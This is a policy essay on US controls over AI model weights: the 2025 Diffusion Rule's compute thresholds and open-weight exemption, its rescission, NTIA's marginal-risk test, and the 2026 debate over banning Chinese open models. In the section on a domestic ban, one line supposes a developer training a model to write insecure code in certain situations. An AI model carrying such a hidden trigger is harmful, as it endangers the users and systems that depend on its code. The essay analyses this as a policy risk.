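A competitor with a closed model can add safeguards later, which would remove other companies' reason for relaxing theirs, but that reason becomes permanent once a model's weights are public. At the lags measured for 2026, a company that applied its clause on relaxing safeguards to every comparable open-weight release might keep its strictest safeguards on a new model for less than a year.

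## Controls on model weights: the 2025 US export rule and the 2026 debate

Some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards when a competitor catches up. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule had a similar clause. It restricted where closed models' weights could go, but exempted a closed model once open-weight models were good enough. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later and began promoting American open-weight models. In 2026 it considered how to stop American companies from using Chinese ones.

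### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

A company would have needed a license to export a closed model's weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have refused one. The main exception was for organizations based in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. They could have kept the weights in those places without a license, and in most other countries if the data center was secure enough, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

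One of the security requirements in the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived by AGORA, was that any connection fast enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a 1.4-terabyte model, such as a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that threshold is about 89 kilobytes per second.

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with restricted American chips. It did not restrict API access, so a customer in Brazil could still have used an American model running in Texas.

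BIS also took some account of distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A closed model trained with 10^25 operations on the answers of a closed teacher that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train would therefore have been over the threshold. With an open-weight teacher, it would probably have stayed under.

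BIS saw no point in controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no model met the threshold at the time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it a month later.

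### The exemption for published weights

Anyone could still publish weights without a license, whatever the model's training compute. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had more compute and kept their best algorithms secret. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", since small companies and safety researchers relied on them.

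Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025), which described an earlier draft of the rule, said that BIS could not have controlled the distribution of open weights even if it had wanted to. That is true of copies already in circulation, but the government could have tried to stop an American company from publishing a new model.

Harithas (2025), of the think tank CSIS, warned that the exemption could encourage foreign companies to switch to open models as an "escape hatch". A company in India that trained a large closed model on American chips would have needed a license to move the weights abroad, but not to publish them. The rule thus gave some developers a reason to publish their weights, which they could not later take back.

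### How a strong open release would have shrunk the rule

BIS also exempted closed models that were no longer far enough ahead of open ones. In the rule's legal text, the threshold for a license works out as:

threshold = max(10^26, C)

C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability meant the combined result on widely used benchmarks. To give companies certainty, C would not fall when algorithms improved. A stronger open model could raise the threshold, but nothing would lower it again:

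| C: operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold | Closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 | 10^26 | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Needs a license |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | Exempt | Exempt |

The top row uses R1's estimated training compute. R1 came close to o1 in reasoning, but it would not have changed the threshold because it took so little compute to train. Only an open model that took a lot of compute to match could have changed it.

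In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the exemption differently, saying that a closed model less powerful than the best open one would not need a license because nobody would have a reason to steal it. By that description, any strong open release would reduce the number of closed models that needed a license, however little compute it took to train. Controls on a new closed model would last only until open models caught up, which would take two to ten months by the estimates for 2026.

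The two versions give opposite results when an efficient open model outperforms a closed model that took more compute to train. Suppose a company has a closed model that is no better than Grok-3 and took as much compute to train, 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better but probably took fewer than 10^26. The closed model would need no license under the introduction's description but would still need one under the legal text. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would have needed no license under either version, so the legal text could have controlled obsolete models while missing some of the most advanced ones.

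A company could also have downloaded published weights, trained them further and exported the result without a license, even if it kept the new weights private. The extra training could take up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher. The first figure is about six times the compute used to train R1.

BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models and thought that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective, so it did not assume that open models would stay years behind. The weak point in its approach was using training compute as a proxy for ability.

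The rule also limited chips. For approved data centers in most countries outside the partner group, BIS set the limits about 12 months behind the chip clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. But people in those countries could already download models less than 12 months behind the frontier.

### Why the Trump administration withdrew it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave three reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's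 *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

None of these reasons concerns open-weight models, and the complaint about second-tier countries was mainly about chips. R1 may have influenced officials, but there is no good evidence that the rule was dropped because open models were catching up.

The Commerce Department told GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the 2025 export rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's opinion is in the Senate record of May 18, 2026, as copied by congress.wiki (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet open to review, but that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

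The promised replacement has also stalled. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department sent a draft to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) notes that the official agenda had listed only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule for rescission. It is therefore unclear whether the department meant to drop the controls on weights.

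### NTIA's report and the marginal-risk test

BIS cited a July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, when it exempted published weights. NTIA had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights.

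BIS was willing to control closed weights based on a forecast about the next generation of models, but NTIA wanted evidence of danger before restricting open ones. The difference is defensible because restricting publication affects everyone who would have used the model, while controlling closed weights mostly affects where a few companies can store them.

But NTIA's approach works only if the government can act within the lag. BIS studied its rule with other agencies for about a year, then gave companies four months to comply with most of it. The total, about 16 months, is longer than any estimate of the lag for 2026. To use NTIA's approach now, a government would have to prepare restrictions before it had evidence that it needed them.

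NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out a test for this earlier in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
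3. Examine the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a type of attack each year and 20 succeed using existing tools. With a new open model, 26 would succeed, but better defenses would stop four of the additional six. The marginal risk is therefore two additional successful attacks a year. A study that tested whether the model could help attackers, but didn't compare it with existing tools, might have attributed all 26 successes to it.

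Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was too thin to measure the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found better evidence that open models had worsened the problem of fake intimate images. The evidence on cyberattacks has since improved because testers in 2026 compared new open models with older open models and closed ones.

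The test is useful for judging whether one more release adds risk. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available, a slightly weaker American model adds little to what attackers can do. Most of the marginal risk comes from the first open model at each level of ability, and in 2026 that model was usually Chinese. This is a good argument against restricting American developers whose models trail the Chinese ones.

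The risk added by each release is a poor guide to the total risk. If the government accepted any release that added no more than two successful attacks a year, ten releases in a row could double the yearly number from 20 to 40, even though each one passed the test. To catch this, the government would also have to compare each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

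### From tolerating open models to promoting them

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left release decisions to developers but called for the federal government to support open-weight models. The plan argued that such models could become global standards in business and research, so whether they were American mattered strategically. It also proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power.

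That month, Özcan and colleagues noted that a senior White House adviser had already spoken in favor of American leadership in open-weight AI. They found no enforceable US framework that specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models.

Supporting American open models and discouraging Chinese ones are compatible goals. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an account of reporting by Axios, says that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. It says a listing would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a license. But the list mainly restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm, so its effect on people downloading free weights from that firm is less certain. Large companies might have stopped using the models anyway, to be safe.

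### The 2026 debate over a ban

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, revived the idea. Four days later, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that parts of the administration were trying again to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Officials were also considering measures short of a ban, such as cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing.

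"Foreign" in practice meant Chinese. The officials were not trying to stop American companies from publishing weights, which would have contradicted the Action Plan.

| When | What officials considered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List | No action against open-weight developers by mid-October 2026 |
| July 2026 | A ban on Chinese models, or pressure on companies not to use them | No general ban |
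| November 2026 | Making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Undecided when Reuters reported it |

Supporters of a ban mainly cited cybersecurity, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026). There was also a commercial argument that if Chinese laboratories had distilled American models, as US agencies would formally allege in September, their cheap copies were taking customers from the companies that had paid for the research.

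Critics said a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. American companies were using Chinese models because they were cheaper and almost as good. Mozilla reported that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Chinese experts quoted by Zhang argued that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American industry without stopping China's progress.

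Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. This seems to describe a choice not to act rather than a formal ruling that ended the matter. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower American response consisting of procurement bans, technical defenses against distillation and support for domestic open models.

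In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they used Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, was one example. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of these models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

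### What a domestic ban could achieve

A ban could change what large American companies do. They have lawyers and auditors, and they often rent computers from American cloud companies that the government could order to stop hosting particular models. The government could also make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the model files.

Copies would remain on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and people could share them directly, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. A small Qwen model fits on a memory stick. Companies can also fine-tune a Chinese model and give it a new name, and a customer several steps down the supply chain may not know where it came from. This would also weaken a disclosure rule.

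How useful a ban would be depends on the danger it is meant to address:

- **Misuse by criminals.** A ban would do very little. A ransomware group abroad could keep using the model, and one in the United States is already breaking the law. Defenders who obeyed the ban would lose a tool that attackers still had.
- **Data reaching China.** This is a risk when a company uses a Chinese developer's app or API. Downloaded weights can run on American servers without sending anything back, so the government could restrict the hosted services and leave the weights alone.
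- **Hidden flaws.** A developer could train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, which is hard to detect. Keeping Chinese models out of government agencies and power grids would address the most serious cases at a much lower cost than a general ban.
- **Dependence on Chinese suppliers.** A ban would reduce this, but a company that already has the weights can keep running them even if the developer stops publishing new ones.

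American users would also lose access to the best open models. In early December, switching to the best American open model would have added almost three months to law-abiding users' lag behind the closed frontier, without changing anyone else's.

The government has a better chance of affecting the lag before a developer publishes a model's weights than after. When BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it also warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Restrictions on chips can delay the next Chinese release, though DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that a lab can do a lot with limited compute.
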